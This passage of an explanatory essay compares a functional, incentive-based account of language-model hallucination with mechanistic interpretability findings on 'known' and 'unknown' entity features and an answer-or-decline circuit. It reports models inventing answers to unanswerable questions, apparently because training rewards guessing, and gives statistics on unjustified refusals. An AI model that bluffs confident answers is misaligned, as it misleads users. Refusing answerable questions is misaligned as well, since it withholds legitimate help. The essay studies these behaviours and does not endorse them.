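The theorem applies to calibrated models, but developers can build a model that isn't calibrated in this sense. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, notes that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues mention a simple system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it would be a poor predictor of ordinary text.

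The result about once-seen facts requires stronger assumptions. Each question must have a single right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, with only one way to write it. Many real facts are easier to guess. For example, someone's name is a clue to their nationality, and their profession to where they studied. A model that uses such clues may do better than chance on people who weren't in its training data, but its mistakes will also be more convincing.

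*Innovation* (2026) points out a limitation of the framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala used in an earlier paper. In that framework, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it said something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The newer theorem avoids this by letting *V* contain any statements we choose to call valid, including ones that never appear in the text. But then the theorem is not specifically about truth. It applies equally well if *E* contains spelling mistakes, and we have to explain separately why models learn spelling more easily than birthdays.

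Kalai and colleagues accept that dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, because it treats a small slip in a biography like a dangerous error about a lift's capacity. They also accept that chatbot users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so a model that behaves well when the question states a penalty for wrong answers may still guess in ordinary conversation.

### Features that mark a name as familiar

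The mechanistic account starts instead from the observation that models often decline to answer. Something inside them must therefore affect whether they decline or guess.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the model for facts about each. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong.

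They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few *features* from a long list. Each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others almost exclusively on unknown ones, regardless of what kind of thing was named. For example, the main "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best distinguished known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

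A feature that goes along with unfamiliar names needn't have any effect on the answer. To test for one, Ferrando and colleagues changed the activations while the model was reading a question:

new activations = *x* + α*d*

Here *x* is the original activations, *d* is the feature's direction, and α is the strength of the change. They tried this on 100 questions about unknown names, using the version of the model that Google had trained as a chatbot:

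- Adding the "unknown" feature made the smallest model, with about two billion weights, refuse nearly every question. It could also make the model refuse to answer about a famous basketball player.
- Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one case, the model had refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, and the change made it invent an answer.
- Altering the weights so that no part of the model could produce the "unknown" direction greatly reduced refusals.

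They compared these changes with adding random features at the same strength. The changes were about twice the size of the activations, so the model may have been in a state that ordinary text never produces. Removing the direction from the weights is better evidence that the model normally uses it. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the reason for the effect. When the model recalls a fact, later attention heads attend to the name and copy information from it. The "unknown" feature made these heads attend to the name less.

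*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a later post that extends Ferrando and colleagues' work to other languages, Anthropic found that Haiku tends to refuse by default and that "known entity" features suppress this tendency. This suggests that a model may invent an answer when a name activates these features but the model hasn't learned the fact requested. Adam Kalai's name is on many published papers, so it could easily activate them even if his birthday never appeared in the training data.

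A model can also recognise a name without having correct information about it. The same post reports that Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic, and that the researchers could still steer the model using the features for familiar names.

### How later studies revise the mechanism

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models from five families. Just before each model began its response, they subtracted the score of its most likely word for declining from the score of its most likely word for answering. The sign of this difference correctly predicted 97.6% of the time whether the model would answer. They then worked out how much each component, including each attention head, raised or lowered the difference.

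In every model, a small group of components, typically about 5%, had most of the influence on the choice between answering and declining. Components that favoured answering tended to come in earlier layers than those that favoured declining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, although their activations contained evidence that those questions had no answer.

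This looks like the reverse of Anthropic's finding. Claude 3.5 Haiku starts with a tendency to refuse, and recognition removes it. In these ten models, a tendency to answer builds up, and a late correction may fail to stop it. Both findings could be right, because the models and the questions differ. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as ones about a passage that didn't contain the answer. They didn't study wrong answers to questions that have a right answer, such as when Kalai's birthday is.

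Strengthening the components that favour declining reduced unjustified answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised unjustified refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. Nguyen and colleagues got a better result by leaving the model unchanged and training a small separate network that uses the components to decide whether to answer. Unjustified refusals fell to 12.7%, and the choice between answering and declining was correct 12.2 percentage points more often. However, the components' labels don't fully describe their roles, since removing the ones that favour answering also made models answer more often.

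*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It describes a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separated real places from invented ones such as "Norlandia", but made words of refusal less likely and pushed the model towards making something up. We can therefore tell that a name is fake from activations that don't lead the model to refuse. This doesn't conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' result, because their direction did affect refusals, but researchers have to establish such an effect separately for each model.

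### The two accounts side by side

| | Functional account | Mechanistic account |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Why do models trained and tested in the usual way guess when they lack a fact? | What inside this model made it answer this question instead of declining? |
| What it predicts | More invention about rarely mentioned facts, and less guessing if training rewards "I don't know" | More invention when a name is familiar but the fact is missing, and more refusals if we add the "unknown" feature |
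| Intervention it recommends | Change the scoring of tests or the reward in training | Change the activations, or read them and decline when they suggest the model doesn't know |
| What would count against it | Models guess just as much after training that rewards declining | Removing the feature changes refusals no more than removing a random one |

If a calibrated model invented far fewer birthdays than the once-seen facts imply, we would know that one of the theorem's assumptions was wrong for real text. The theorem itself would still hold, because it is mathematics and an experiment can't refute it.

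The two accounts are mostly compatible. Nguyen and colleagues found that the signals for declining to answer were too weak, and on the functional account this may be because training rarely rewarded strengthening them. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, rewarding only one for saying "I don't know", and checking whether the late components are stronger in the rewarded copy. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the model before its chatbot training, and the same features affected the chatbot's refusals. Later training that rewarded refusing may therefore have used a way of recognising names that the model had already learned in pretraining.

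The two explanations do conflict over some cases. If only the number of right answers mattered, a model should guess a birthday even for Wilson Brown, because a 1 in 365 chance of being right is better than none. But Gemma 2 often refuses such questions. Ferrando and colleagues note that its developers deliberately included examples that encourage refusal, so training does not reward only guessing. The functional account has to be the weaker claim that the rewards for guessing often outweigh the rewards for declining.

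We could also compare obscure facts about famous people with obscure facts about people the model has never encountered. If both kinds are equally rare in the training text and equally hard to guess, the mechanistic account, unlike the functional one, gives us reason to expect the model to invent more facts about the famous people, because their names would suppress the refusal.

### If the mechanism were different

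Most of the functional account would still hold if the models' internal workings turned out to be quite different. The theorem concerns the probabilities a model gives to statements, so it applies to a transformer, an older kind of network, or a table of word counts. The argument about scoring applies to anything that gains from a higher score, including students. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied seem to have different mechanisms for determining whether they answer, but the functional account could explain why all of them sometimes guess. Many explanations can fit the same network, so researchers could have misdescribed one of these circuits, but correcting the description wouldn't require changing the explanation by reward.

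Because the functional account is this general, it can't explain why one model invents an answer and another declines, unless their training differed in some relevant way. Hempel's objection also applies, because the account can't explain why a model uses one circuit rather than another to decline.

Kalai and colleagues accept that some hallucinations depend on how the model works. For example, models are known for inventing references to books and articles. The argument about once-seen facts predicts few of these errors, because publications tend to be mentioned in many places, such as authors' web pages and other papers' references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, which is a claim about the network's internal workings.

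Counting letters is another example. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. Models receive text as tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data, in which case the difference lies in how they work out the answer.
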